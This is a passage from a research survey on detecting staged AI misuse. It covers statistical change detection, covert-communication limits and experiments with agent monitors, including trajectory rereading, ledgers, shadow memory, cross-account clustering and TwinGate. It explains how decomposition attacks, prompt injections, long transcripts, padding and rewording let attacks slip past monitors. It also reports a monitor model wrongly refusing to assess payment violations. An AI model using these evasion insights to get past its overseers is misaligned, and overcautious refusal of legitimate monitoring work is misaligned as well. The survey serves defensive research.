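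If the service has a million accounts and tolerates one false alarm a day, each account may have one false alarm per million days. The threshold is then ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, and the average delay is about 310 days. Tolerating 100 false alarms a day would reduce the delay only to about 207 days. A better formula would not help much either. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) recounts a proof by Gary Lorden that, as false alarms become rare, no test has a substantially shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. Better signals would shorten the delay more than either change.

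The monitor also has to be tuned for the right kind of attack. In this example, if the attack produces the signal on fewer than about 14.5% of days, the average daily change in the score is negative. The score then keeps returning to zero, like the decaying score in the earlier example, and crosses the threshold only by chance. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that most analyses of badly tuned CUSUM tests assume this does not happen. Tuning the test for a weaker attack avoids the problem but slows detection of stronger ones.

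Researchers have begun to use CUSUM on AI systems, but the two methods described here do not yet have the guarantee that makes it attractive in theory. *SafeDream* (2026) adds up risk scores over the turns of a conversation, after subtracting the average score of benign conversations. Subtracting exactly the average leaves the total with no downward drift in ordinary use, so it could reach the threshold by chance in a long enough conversation. *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) accumulates evidence of slow prompt injection, but reports that its monitor has no calibrated false-alarm rate.

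### Half the signal, four times the wait

Suppose an account produces λ weak signals a day in ordinary use, and misuse adds δ more. After t days, misuse has added δt signals. The ordinary total also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(λt) if the signals are independent and arrive at a steady average rate. The excess becomes noticeable when it is c times this standard deviation:

δt = c√(λt), so t = c²λ/δ²

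The signal grows in proportion to time while the noise grows only with the square root of time, so even a faint excess eventually becomes detectable. But because δ is squared, halving it quadruples the detection time. The table assumes four ordinary signals a day and requires an excess of three standard deviations.

| Extra signals a day | Days until detection | Extra signals by then |
|---|---|---|
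| 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 144 | 72 |
| 0.25 | 576 | 144 |

A slower attacker therefore gets more done before detection, but takes much longer. CUSUM behaves in almost the same way. If the slow attack in the earlier example produced the signal on 15% of days instead of 20%, and the operator tuned the test for that rate, the detection delay would rise from about 310 days to about 1,130.

Researchers in covert communication study the same problem from the sender's side. In *Hiding Information in Noise*, Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015) consider a sender who hides a radio transmission in background noise while a warden listens. Over n time slots, the total noise varies by an amount proportional to √n, so the sender can hide only about that much extra power. This limits the hidden message to about √n bits, a result known as the square-root law. A sender with four times as many slots can hide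 only twice as much, so the average hidden rate falls towards zero as n grows. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (2024) extends the analysis from the usual bell-shaped noise to other kinds.

A version for network traffic is closer to the monitoring problem. In *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion*, Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2019) consider someone who adds packets to a random stream with an average rate of λ. They prove that over a time T, the sender can add a number of packets proportional to √(λT) while the warden can do barely better than guess whether any were added. If the number grows faster than this, the warden can detect the insertion with near certainty over a long enough period just by counting packets.

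The law helps a defender who faces continuous theft, because a thief who keeps up a constant rate will eventually be detected. It helps less when a few steps are enough to do the damage. The four-step theft needs only four requests, which could easily fall within the ordinary variation of a busy account.

The result also depends on strong assumptions:

- The warden knows the normal rate. If the monitor's estimate may be wrong by 5%, the error in the expected total grows in proportion to time, and more data will never reveal an excess smaller than that.
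- The warden knows when the hidden activity would take place. Bash and colleagues report that a sender can hide more if the warden doesn't.
- The sender knows how noisy the warden's observations are. *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020) states that a sender who cannot put a lower bound on this noise can hide even less.
- The hidden packets look like all the others. A monitor that reads an agent's requests can do better than one that only counts them.
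- The hidden activity comes on top of normal activity. In steganography, which hides messages inside images or other files, the message replaces part of the original, and Bash and colleagues report that the square-root limit does not always hold.

### How long intruders have

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that the median intrusion it investigated in 2024 had lasted 11 days before detection, down from 416 days in 2011. The fall is partly due to ransomware, because its operators reveal themselves when they demand payment. An 11-day attack would end before even the shortest delay in the table above had passed, so a monitor would need stronger signals to stop it.

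At the other extreme, Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to China, kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years, according to a February 2024 report by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners. The group relied heavily on valid accounts and on tools already installed on the victims' machines, which produce few alerts. Five years is longer than any delay in the table, so in principle even very weak signals could have added up to enough evidence to detect the group, if the victims had kept the records and known what normal use looked like. These figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has found.

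An attacker who goes slowly is more likely to lose access before finishing, because each extra day is another chance that someone changes a password, fixes the weakness or closes the account. If the chance is 1% a day, the attacker has a 70% probability of still having access after 36 days, but only 24% after 144 days. What the attacker has learned also goes out of date. Alsaleh and van Oorschot, in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, point out that many networks constantly add and remove machines and services, so a map made in January may be wrong by June.

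Delaying an attacker can help defenders even if they don't catch the attacker. The Berkeley laboratory blocked the scanners that Bro flagged. It told Jung and colleagues that attackers usually broke into a machine within hours when this blocking failed, but took days to weeks when it worked. Such delays may make other targets more attractive to criminals who want quick money. Volt Typhoon's persistence suggests that delays matter less to a state preparing for a future conflict.

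### Keeping a score for each suspect

A monitor can track a long campaign without storing all the raw data. *Knowing Who to Watch* (Chivers, Clark and colleagues, 2010) describes a method that keeps one running score for each person or machine that might be an attacker. Each event is used to update a score and then discarded. A high score prompts a closer investigation.

Each event raises the scores of everyone who might have caused it. The size of the increase depends on how likely such an event is to be an attack, how many suspects there are, and how certain it is that the culprit is among them. If the culprit is certainly among n suspects and the event is an attack with probability p, the program multiplies each suspect's score by

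1 + p / [n(1 − p)]

An event that the program can trace to one machine, with p = 7.6%, multiplies that machine's score by 1.082. An event that could have come from any of 33 machines, with p = 4.3%, multiplies each machine's score by 1.0014. The first event raises the logarithm of a machine's score about 58 times as much as the second.

Chivers and colleagues tested this on a simulated network of 3,000 machines, which produced about 150 false alarms a minute. Two hijacked machines each produced one suspicious event every ten minutes and usually hid which machine in their part of the network had sent it. Over 10,000 minutes, about a week, the network produced 1.5 million events, of which the program could trace only about 11 to the first attacker.

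Both attackers ended with clearly higher scores than the ordinary machines shown for comparison. A simple count of events did not separate the attackers from their neighbours, and gave the highest scores to machines in the largest parts of the network, where more false alarms occurred. When the researchers made the source of each event less certain, the scores fell but the attackers still ranked highest.

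This is good evidence for weighting events by how precisely they identify a suspect, but weaker evidence that the method catches slow attackers. Each attacker produced about 1,000 events in a week, twice as many as an ordinary machine, and all the ordinary machines behaved alike. On a real network, an administrator's computer might produce more suspicious events than an intruder's. The published comparison also shows each attacker beside only one representative neighbour.

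One eight-byte score for each of a million accounts would take up only 8 megabytes. But if the service keeps only the score and deletes the events behind it, a reviewer can see that an account is suspicious but not why, and the customer has nothing specific to dispute.

### Keeping a case file

*Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes ANCHOR, which uses a language model to investigate activity recorded in provenance graphs. ANCHOR divides the logs into 15-minute windows and looks for interactions that are unusual for that network. It joins windows into a queue if they share a rare pattern, such as the same program playing the same unusual role.

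The language model then compares the pieces in the queue, one at a time, with descriptions of normal network activity and with a case file, which contains the confirmed evidence, a summary of the attack so far and the stages it has reached. If the model rates a piece as highly suspicious, ANCHOR adds it to the file. The model therefore reads a short file instead of the whole history, which matters because monitors can lose accuracy on long transcripts.

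Zheng and colleagues tested ANCHOR on six sets of recordings from DARPA exercises, after correcting some of the labels that mark when attacks took place. In total, its detector selected 48 of the 51 windows that contained attacks and 36 of the about 1,200 that did not. Its recall was therefore 94% and its precision 57%, before any review by the language model.

They also counted how many known traces of the attacks, such as malicious files and addresses, appeared in the final reports. On one set of recordings, ANCHOR's reports included 14 of 16, compared with 7 for an earlier system, OCR-APT, using the same language model. On the two sets from Android devices, its reports included only 3 of 14 and 7 of 18. Most of the improvement over reading the selected evidence alone came from descriptions of normal activity, with a smaller amount from the case file.

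One attack stopped in the evening and resumed the next morning from a different control server. ANCHOR put both days in one case and recognised the new server's role because the case file already described the program that the server was communicating with. This is encouraging, but a one-night pause is short compared with weeks or months.

ANCHOR missed three windows. In two of them, the attacker had switched to different programs and files, so neighbouring windows had no rare pattern in common to link them. The third contained little activity that the logs could record.

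ANCHOR's main limitation in detecting staged misuse is its rule for what enters the case file. The rule keeps early mistakes from influencing later judgements, but it also excludes evidence that is still only suspicious after a second check. Ten such pieces count no more than one does, so an attack made up entirely of weak signals might never open a case.

A service could combine the two designs, using running scores to find accounts worth investigating and case files to investigate them. One reason to use them in that order is cost. Analysing a full day of logs with ANCHOR cost $0.67 on one set of recordings and $1.31 on another. This is cheap for a company's own network, but at a similar price per account, a service with a million accounts would pay around a million dollars a day.

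## Experiments on monitors that follow a single trajectory

When all the steps of an attack fall within one run, the simplest way to give a monitor memory is to have it reread the whole run so far at each step. Some monitors take notes during the run instead. Others link related steps before judging them, which is closer to alert correlation.

### Rereading the conversation at every step

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest approach. It introduces DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks covering agent work, image generation and question answering, each with a version divided into innocent-looking steps. The divided attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

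Chen and colleagues' monitor is a small language model. Each time a request arrives, it reads all the user's requests so far and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. If the estimate passes a threshold, it stops the conversation. The best version had a defence success rate of 93%, higher than the rates for the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 and the reasoning model o3-mini. It also cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%. They conclude that defending against such attacks is "surprisingly easy".

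The scoring is generous, however. A flag counts as correct if it comes at or before the step that makes the harmful goal achievable, so a flag on the first request earns full credit. DecomposedHarm contains only the user's messages, without the agent's replies or tool calls.

Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful and 583 benign tasks from DecomposedHarm and had Gemma 4, an open model from Google, fill in the agent's missing side of each conversation, including the tool outputs. They then compared a monitor that reads only the agent's latest message with one that rereads the whole conversation. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a random harmful run scores higher than a random benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

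Rereading the earlier steps raised the AUC for all nine models that ran both monitors, by 0.033 to 0.089. With Gemma as the monitor and a false positive rate of at most 10%, recall rose from 78% to 96%. A version that reread everything but rated only the agent's latest action reached 94%, so most of the gain seems to come from seeing the earlier steps. These results are good evidence that memory helps within a run.

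Pramod and colleagues also tried nine monitor prompts from the DecomposedHarm study. With each of the four that included worked examples, Gemma gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of benign runs, so no threshold could keep false alarms within the 10% limit.

An attacker might also mix unrelated requests into the conversation. Chen and colleagues inserted many random tasks and report that their monitors remained robust. Pramod and colleagues inserted a harmless request into about half of the gaps between harmful ones, which lengthened the average harmful run from 30 messages to 42. Rereading still worked on Gemma despite this modest padding, with recall falling by one to five percentage points and the AUC changing by at most 0.012.

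### When the flag comes

A monitor can recognise a harmful run and still raise the flag at the wrong moment. To measure this, Pramod and colleagues define a harm window with three points in the run:

- E is the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself.
- O is the first message in which it commits to the attacker's final goal.
- O_exec is the first tool call at or after O, which carries out that goal.

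The harm window runs from E to O_exec. In one run, the user wants a company's financial records. The agent drafts a deceptive email to employees at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It commits to sending the stolen records to the attacker at message 67 and sends them at message 68. The window therefore runs from message 25 (E) to message 68 (O_exec). A first flag at message 14 is early, and one at message 71 is too late to stop the theft.

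The full benchmark has about 6,200 runs, including 2,828 that contain prompt injections and 1,644 in which the agent refuses a harmful request. The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. The table gives results for four of them on the divided attacks, with Gemma as the monitor. One of the four, extract-and-evaluate, calls the model twice. The first call selects quotations from the conversation, and the second scores only those quotations and the original task.

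| What the monitor scores | AUC | Recall | First flag in the window, best threshold | First flag in the window, threshold set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The latest action, seen alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| The overall intent of the conversation | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| The latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 21.4% |
| Selected quotations | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 37.8% |

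The AUC can be high even when the timing is poor, because the AUC uses only the highest score in each run, not its position. Suppose that in the theft example above, a monitor gives a score of 9 at message 14, and that it scores no benign run above 5. The monitor separates the two kinds of run perfectly, but it flags the theft outside the window.

Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, and at most 3% of harmful runs were flagged late. The monitor that rates overall intent has the highest AUC but the worst timing. Its timing is poor partly because it also scores the user's messages, so it often flags the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment, one message too early to count. Counting only its scores on the agent's messages raised the share of first flags in the window from 16.6% to 41.0%.

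Early flags are not necessarily mistakes. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them, and 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting the deceptive email, which their definition excludes from the window. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, and only one had no harmful content before it. An operator trying to prevent a theft might welcome a flag on the draft. But a company training its staff to recognise phishing would write a similar email, so acting on the draft alone would also interrupt legitimate work.

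The runs with refusals show a related problem. Some of them copy a harmful run up to the first harmful commitment, where the agent declines. On most models, monitors that rate actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these runs. The monitor that rates overall intent usually scored the refusal at 8 or more out of 10, since a message declining to help with fraud is also evidence that someone asked for it. These flags prevent no harm in that run, but a service that keeps a record on each account might still want them because the user did make the requests.

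The same monitor failed on prompt injection, with an AUC of 0.521. The benign runs in that test also contain a malicious instruction, which the agent ignores, so the text looks suspicious whether or not the agent follows the instruction. Rating the agent's latest action instead raised the AUC to 0.985.

### What length does

The runs in these tests are short. By contrast, a typical session with Anthropic's Claude Code exceeds 100,000 tokens (word fragments), according to *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a system for checking tool calls before they run.

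Frontier models miss more dangerous actions in transcripts of this length or longer. On MonitorBench, whose transcripts show a coding agent disabling a firewall, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. Reminding the monitor after every tool call to look for dangerous actions helped with obvious attacks, but not with the subtler MonitorBench attacks when there were long stretches of harmless work before and after them. Checking the run at several points also helped, because the monitor then saw some dangerous actions while they were still recent.

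Each attack in those tests occupied a short stretch of the transcript. A theft whose steps were spread across the run could be harder to recognise, because the monitor would have to find several steps and connect them.

Performance on short runs is also a poor guide to performance on long ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports tests of seven monitors on runs of 2 to 64 turns. Two monitors that were nearly perfect on short runs did barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-run results predicted the drop.

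Rereading a long run also takes a lot of compute. If a run has 200 messages of 100 tokens each, a monitor that rereads the conversation at every message processes about 2 million tokens, compared with 20,000 for one that reads each message once. AgentTrust reduces the compute needed by storing earlier results and, where possible, examining only what has changed.

Longer reasoning makes a monitor more expensive to run, with mixed results. In the tests by Pramod and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning made Qwen3.6 produce 38 to 113 times as much output and slightly lowered its AUC with all four prompts. It raised Gemma's AUC by 0.013 to 0.036. On the much longer MonitorBench transcripts, more reasoning usually improved recall.

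### Separating the facts from the judgement

Long trajectories can also lead a monitor to rate everything as suspicious. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that reads a user's emails to find out what she owes her friends and then pays them. In the malicious runs, the agent breaks a rule, for example by paying the wrong person or splitting one forbidden payment into several smaller ones. Each malicious run has a benign counterpart without the violation, and the monitor rates both from 1 to 5.

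The researchers measured the suspicion gap:

suspicion gap = mean score of malicious runs − mean score of benign runs

Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave benign runs higher scores than malicious ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the gap between benign and malicious scores had almost disappeared by 50,000 tokens.

Yang and colleagues then divided the work between two calls to a model. The first reads the whole run and writes a ledger of relevant facts, without judging them. The second reads only the ledger, compares it with the rules and gives a score. For the four-step theft, a ledger might read:

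1. The agent scanned the network and found a database server, db-7.
2. It tested passwords on db-7, and one worked.
3. It exported the customer table from db-7 to a file.
4. It sent that file to an address outside the company.

This places the four steps next to each other, no matter how much other work came between them. With Sonnet 4.5, the ledger kept the gap above 1.5 for most types of violation in runs of more than 50,000 tokens. Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest of the seven models tested, gained little on the harder types.

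However, some of the improvement may come from more specific prompts rather than from the ledger. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate extraction prompt for each type of violation, specifying what kind of fact the first call should collect. The standard monitor received only general instructions to look for suspicious behaviour.

Claude Haiku 4.5 often refused to assess the split payments, which most resemble staged misuse, apparently because it misclassified the request as one for help with money laundering. It refused every time in runs of up to 40,000 tokens. Neutral wording in the first call solved this, but the resulting ledger sometimes recorded facts with so little context that the second call did not identify the pattern as harmful.

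### Learning what to remember

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ShadowMem, which updates a short security memory before each action. A judge then reads this memory and the proposed action, and approves or blocks the action. Unlike a ledger written after the run, this check can stop an action before the agent takes it.

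In one example, a user asks the agent to find a strategy document, look up an outside contact and email the document to that person. The memory first records that the document is confidential and then that the contact works for a possible competitor. The judge approves the two searches and blocks the email. The same approach could stop the upload in the four-step theft.

A small model, Qwen3-4B, both updates the memory and acts as the judge. In training, a memory update earns credit for the judge's later correct decisions as well as for the next one, which encourages the model to keep details that seem unimportant at first. The experiments compared versions that read the memory with versions that read the raw trajectory.

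| What the judge reads | Training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trajectory | None | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| Raw trajectory | Judge | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Memory | None | 0% | 0% |
| Memory | Judge only | 12.5% | 88.9% |
| Memory | Judge and memory | 8.3% | 94.4% |

The version with memory blocked everything until it was trained. After training, it stopped more attacks than the judge that read the raw trajectory, interrupted less harmless work and used 7,000 extra tokens per task instead of 12,900. Training accounts for more of the improvement than memory does, since training alone reduced successful attacks from 62.5% to 16.7%.

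The differences between the trained versions are also based on very few cases. At most 41 attacks and 18 harmless tasks remained for testing. The attack figures in the table are all multiples of 1/24, so the gap between 16.7% and 8.3% is probably two attacks. The experiment is also weak evidence about long runs, because the average attack lasted only 3.4 turns, although the longest lasted 24.

Omissions from the memory also affect how many attacks succeed. When the researchers pushed the model hardest to keep the memory short, 20.8% of attacks succeeded. The same share succeeded when they removed the instruction to compare events with known attack patterns.

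### Linking steps before judging them

Unlike a ledger, an alert correlator also records why two events belong together. A few agent monitors now do something similar.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes TRACE, by Mittapalli and colleagues, as a loop of triage, inspection and judgement that looks for hidden malicious behaviour in long runs. Triage resembles a network sensor, which picks out events that deserve attention. Inspection resembles the verification component in Valeur and colleagues' pipeline, and judgement resembles the analyst's job. A loop can also return to the record for more evidence, whereas that pipeline passes alerts in one direction. The main difference is that a correlator links alerts by a fixed rule, such as a shared address, which an analyst can check. A language model can also connect steps by their meaning, but its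 reasons may be harder to verify.

Other designs still use fixed rules. *ChainWatch* (2026), so far only a design specification, proposes a statistical model that assigns each tool call to a stage of an attack, and rules that flag suspicious sequences of stages. AgentTrust compares a session's history with seven predefined attack chains, according to Wang and colleagues. Like the templates in network correlation, both designs can recognise only sequences that somebody has written down.

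Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tested whether explicit links help a language model. In their setting the user is honest and the agent itself pursues a hidden harmful goal while doing system administration. They started with an extract-and-evaluate monitor and added notes from three tools:

- A provenance graph links steps that use the same file, software package or outside resource, such as one step that writes a file and a later one that runs it.
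- Two security scanners look for passwords, keys and sensitive commands.
- A "task contract" lists what the user's request permits, and a program flags any action outside it.

The test used 620 benign runs and 1,037 attacks from MonitoringBench, a collection of attacks designed to be hard to detect. Six inexpensive models served as monitors, each tested with and without the notes but with otherwise identical instructions. The notes raised the AUC for all six. At a 5% false positive rate, five of the six models also had higher recall with the notes than both the same model without them and a monitor that read only the agent's actions.

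The researchers also sorted the attacks that the monitors had missed without the notes.

| Why the monitor failed | Failures | Corrected by the notes |
|---|---|---|
| It did not notice the attack | 621 | 149 (24.0%) |
| It found only part of the attack | 34 | 7 (20.6%) |
| It described the harm but accepted an innocent explanation | 273 | 63 (23.1%) |
| It identified the attack but scored it too low | 272 | 86 (31.6%) |

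This comparison is the best-controlled evidence that an explicit record of links and effects helps more than the text alone, because both versions extracted evidence from the same full transcripts. However, about three quarters of the failures remained. The results also do not show how much the provenance graph contributed by itself. The monitor had found part of an attack in only 34 of the 1,200 failures, and those are the cases where links between steps should help most directly. In almost half of the failures, it had detected the harm but treated it as acceptable or rated it too low.

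Like AuthGraph, the task contract would not work against a malicious user, but the provenance graph could still connect the steps, and the scanners could still flag the password test.

An experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland, which Pramod and colleagues summarise, also supports keeping explicit records. An agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that only received more of the history missed the task, but one that tracked how suspicious links built up caught it.

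Selecting evidence without recording how it fits together helps less consistently. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, the extract-and-evaluate monitor had the best timing on Gemma. On Qwen3.6, however, 48% of its first flags fell in the window, compared with 51% for the monitor that reread everything and rated the latest action.

### Synthetic runs and common misuse

In Pramod and colleagues' divided attacks, Gemma generated every agent reply and tool output, and no tools ran. A simulated scan may return just what the next step needs, whereas a real network scan can time out, return pages of irrelevant detail or miss the server the attacker wants. The attacker then has to try again, which produces extra signals and clutter.

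Gemma also had the attacker's goal in its context as it wrote, which might have left clues for the monitors. The researchers tested this by regenerating 50 harmful runs without the goal, and the AUC after eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881. This makes such a leak less likely, but they acknowledge that simulated outputs could differ between harmful and benign runs in other ways.

The timing results depend on uncertain labels. Claude Opus 5 marked the first harmful commitment in each run. When GPT-5.6 Sol independently labelled 40 of the runs, it marked exactly the same message in 27. Most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all, so a monitor could score lower just because it used a different standard for harm.

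As in other tests of agent monitors, misuse is far more common here than in real use, with 1,164 harmful runs and 583 benign ones among the divided attacks. A false positive rate of 10% would be unworkable at realistic base rates, but a stricter threshold may not exist, because the monitors gave many benign runs the highest possible score. When false positives were limited to 2%, the three main Gemma monitors had a usable threshold in only one of six cases across divided attacks and prompt injections.

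The benign runs from DecomposedHarm are also ordinary multi-step tasks. They don't include legitimate tasks that resemble misuse, such as authorised security tests, so the measured false positive rates may be too low.

Fixed recordings also cannot measure how well a monitor resists an attacker who adapts to it. Pramod and colleagues had a model reword recorded attacks to avoid detection, but it could not change what the agent had done, and it succeeded on at most 5 of 40 attacks in any test. They contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks in which the agent chooses its own actions with evasion in mind. A Claude Opus 4.6 monitor with a 1% false positive rate missed 20 of these attacks in all ten attempts.

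## Combining evidence across accounts: experiments and a proven limit

If an attacker gives each step of the theft to a different account, no trajectory contains more than one step, so rereading a trajectory from the start does not help the monitor. The monitor has to compare activity across accounts that may belong to unrelated users.

In the distributed attack that Brown and colleagues built to test monitors, a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, supervises sub-agents that use a stronger one, GPT-5.2. The weaker model alone solved none of ten hard exercises from Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles, but it solved 37% by directing the stronger one. At modest false positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught almost every attack whose steps shared one session, but only 20% of the distributed ones.

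### Clustering requests from different accounts

Their own monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and the session so far, and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. A second model turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The program compares this embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of requests, from all accounts. It adds the request to the nearest clusters, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
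4. Each cluster keeps its suspicious requests, without duplicates, sorted by score. The program adds up the k highest scores.
5. If the sum passes a threshold and at least k earlier requests each pass a lower one, a language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones. It then allows or refuses the new request. The program also calls this model when a single request scores high, though not high enough for an outright refusal.

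Suppose four accounts each ask for one step of the theft, and the ordinary monitor scores the map 0.3, the password test 0.5, the export 0.5 and the upload 0.4. No single score would justify a refusal. Suppose also that k is 3, the threshold is 1.2 and all four requests fall in one cluster. When the upload arrives, the three earlier scores add up to 1.3, which exceeds the threshold, so the language model reads the four requests together and can refuse the upload. If the password test had fallen in a different cluster, the other two earlier scores would add up to only 0.8 and the upload would go through.

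The first four steps resemble how Valdes and Skinner grouped network alerts, but they use one learned similarity measure instead of separate scores for addresses, times and attack classes. The language model then takes the analyst's role. It is instructed to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one, and is warned that the policy may block legitimate security work.

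The monitor is fast because it compares a new request with clusters instead of with every earlier transcript. Brown and colleagues give the cost of a request as

T = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + q·C

The first term is the computation for the ordinary monitor, which a service would run anyway. The second covers comparing an embedding of d numbers with M cluster centres and sorting the results. C is the computation for the language model's review, and q is 1 if the request needs that review and 0 if not. With 1,000 numbers per embedding, comparing a request with a million earlier transcripts would take a billion multiplications, while comparing it with 2,000 clusters would take 2 million. q is 0 for about 99% of requests, so their delay stays close to that of the ordinary monitor. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of clusters.

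### What clustering gained

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues scattered the conversations from their attacks among benign ones. Recall in the table is by campaign.

| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Recall | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
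| 100 | Ordinary, best setting | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |

One of the larger streams had 272 attack conversations and 27,200 benign ones. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor refused about 400 of the benign conversations. Even if it had also refused every attack conversation, only about 40% of its refusals would have been correct, and the share would be lower at a realistic base rate.

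Clustering also caught attacks sooner. With the larger background, it cut the 99th percentile of harmful steps before detection from 37.2 to 25.4, counting missed attacks at their full length.

Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as the benign background grows. The table shows this only indirectly because the false positive rates differ. The gap in recall was 6 to 12 percentage points with the smaller background and about 11 with the larger one. But to reach a recall of around 85%, the clustering monitor had to refuse about 3% of benign conversations with the smaller background and 4.3% with the larger one. A likely reason is that more traffic puts more unrelated requests into each cluster, which is again the problem of chance chains. A large service would have far more than 100 benign conversations for each harmful one, and nobody has published a test of this monitor at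 that scale.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They produced more than 100,000 attacks from 1,159 user IDs and found two main weaknesses. Rewording could scatter one attack across neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory for too long and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues then changed the monitor to check a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest, remove duplicates, and rank the evidence by how suspicious it was.

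Unexpectedly, the monitor in this exercise also became better at catching jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its refusals) as related attempts accumulated in other sessions. People who develop a jailbreak try many similar versions of it, often from different accounts. This repetition is probably easier to detect than a theft whose steps all differ. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works very hard at disguise can still get part of a task done.

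### TwinGate, a monitor without account data

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to work without any information about who sends a request, using only the text. Linking the pieces of one harmful task this way is hard because they may have little in common. For example, a question about old wiring and one about the heat of electrical cables can both help an arsonist, but an ordinary embedding may not place them close together.

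TwinGate therefore trains an embedding model to place requests by their purpose. In training, the model sees many harmful goals, each with the pieces that several other models had split it into. For each harmful piece i, training reduces the quantity

Lᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) ]

Here z is a request's embedding, P(i) is the set of other pieces of the same goal, p runs over that set, and j runs over every other request in the batch. The constant τ controls how sharply the model separates near from far. The quantity falls as a piece moves closer to the other pieces of its goal than to everything else. Benign requests appear only in the sum over j, so training pushes harmful pieces away from them but never pulls benign requests together. When the researchers also clustered benign requests by goal, performance fell sharply.

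In use, TwinGate keeps two embeddings of every earlier request, one from an ordinary model and one from the trained model. If the ordinary embedding shows that a new request nearly repeats an earlier one, TwinGate copies the earlier decision, which helps avoid blocking the many people who ask the same harmless question. If there is no near repeat, TwinGate uses the trained model's embedding to find the earlier request closest in purpose, and blocks the new request if the match is close enough. The first piece of an attack always passes because it has nothing to match. Requiring two matches instead of one reduced recall from 77% to 73%, and requiring three reduced it to 51%.

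TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of attacks whose goals were absent from its training data, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. That rate is per request, so it is not directly comparable to the 1.47% in the clustering experiment, which is per conversation. At 0.2% per request, a conversation with 20 requests would have about a 4% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors were independent. Attackers who knew the monitor's exact weights and adapted to them succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 99% without a monitor.

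The benign requests came from collections of ordinary questions and instructions, and the researchers removed any that a safety filter flagged. This filtering probably also removed many legitimate questions about security, the benign requests most likely to match an attack. TwinGate cannot distinguish one person asking two related questions from two people each asking one.

TwinGate processes more than 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors, about eight times as many as the language-model monitors the researchers compared it with. One processor with 40 GB of memory holds up to 6 million earlier requests, or about an hour of traffic at full speed. To link the network map from Monday to the password test on Thursday, TwinGate would have to keep about 440 million requests, which would fill 74 such processors for each of the two sets of embeddings.

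TwinGate can merge similar old requests into one to save memory. In a test that spaced the pieces of each attack as far apart as possible, it worked well with room for only a quarter of all requests and deteriorated noticeably at 15%. This is good evidence that a monitor can compress its history. But a quarter of all requests is a number that keeps growing, so a service with fixed memory would eventually fall below that share.

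### Why identical logs can hide one attacker or three strangers

Both designs treat similarity as a sign that requests belong together. Bowen Sun, first author on the TwinGate paper, then led a study of what happens when this assumption fails.

Suppose three new accounts each ask a service one question: how to list the machines on a network, how to test whether old passwords still work, and how to export a database table. The questions may come from administrators at three different companies, or from one thief who will combine the answers. The service's log can be identical in both cases, including the wording, order and timing, because the only difference is who reads the answers. Any monitor that decides from the log alone must therefore treat the two cases alike.

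Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove this formally in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. Their result also covers everything a service can compute from its log, such as embeddings, suspicion scores and draft answers, because none of these adds information about who will combine the answers. A better language model could identify more precisely what each request makes possible, but it still could not determine where the answer would go.

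### The price of stopping an attack

The service can still stop the thief by refusing some of these questions to everyone. Sun and colleagues calculate how many honest users this would affect. Their main assumption is that roles are exchangeable: among all the requests for the same step, each is equally likely to be the attacker's, given everything the monitor can observe. They also assume that the attacker makes one attempt at each step and has no other route to the goal, and that no request counts towards more than one task. The lowest possible attack success is then
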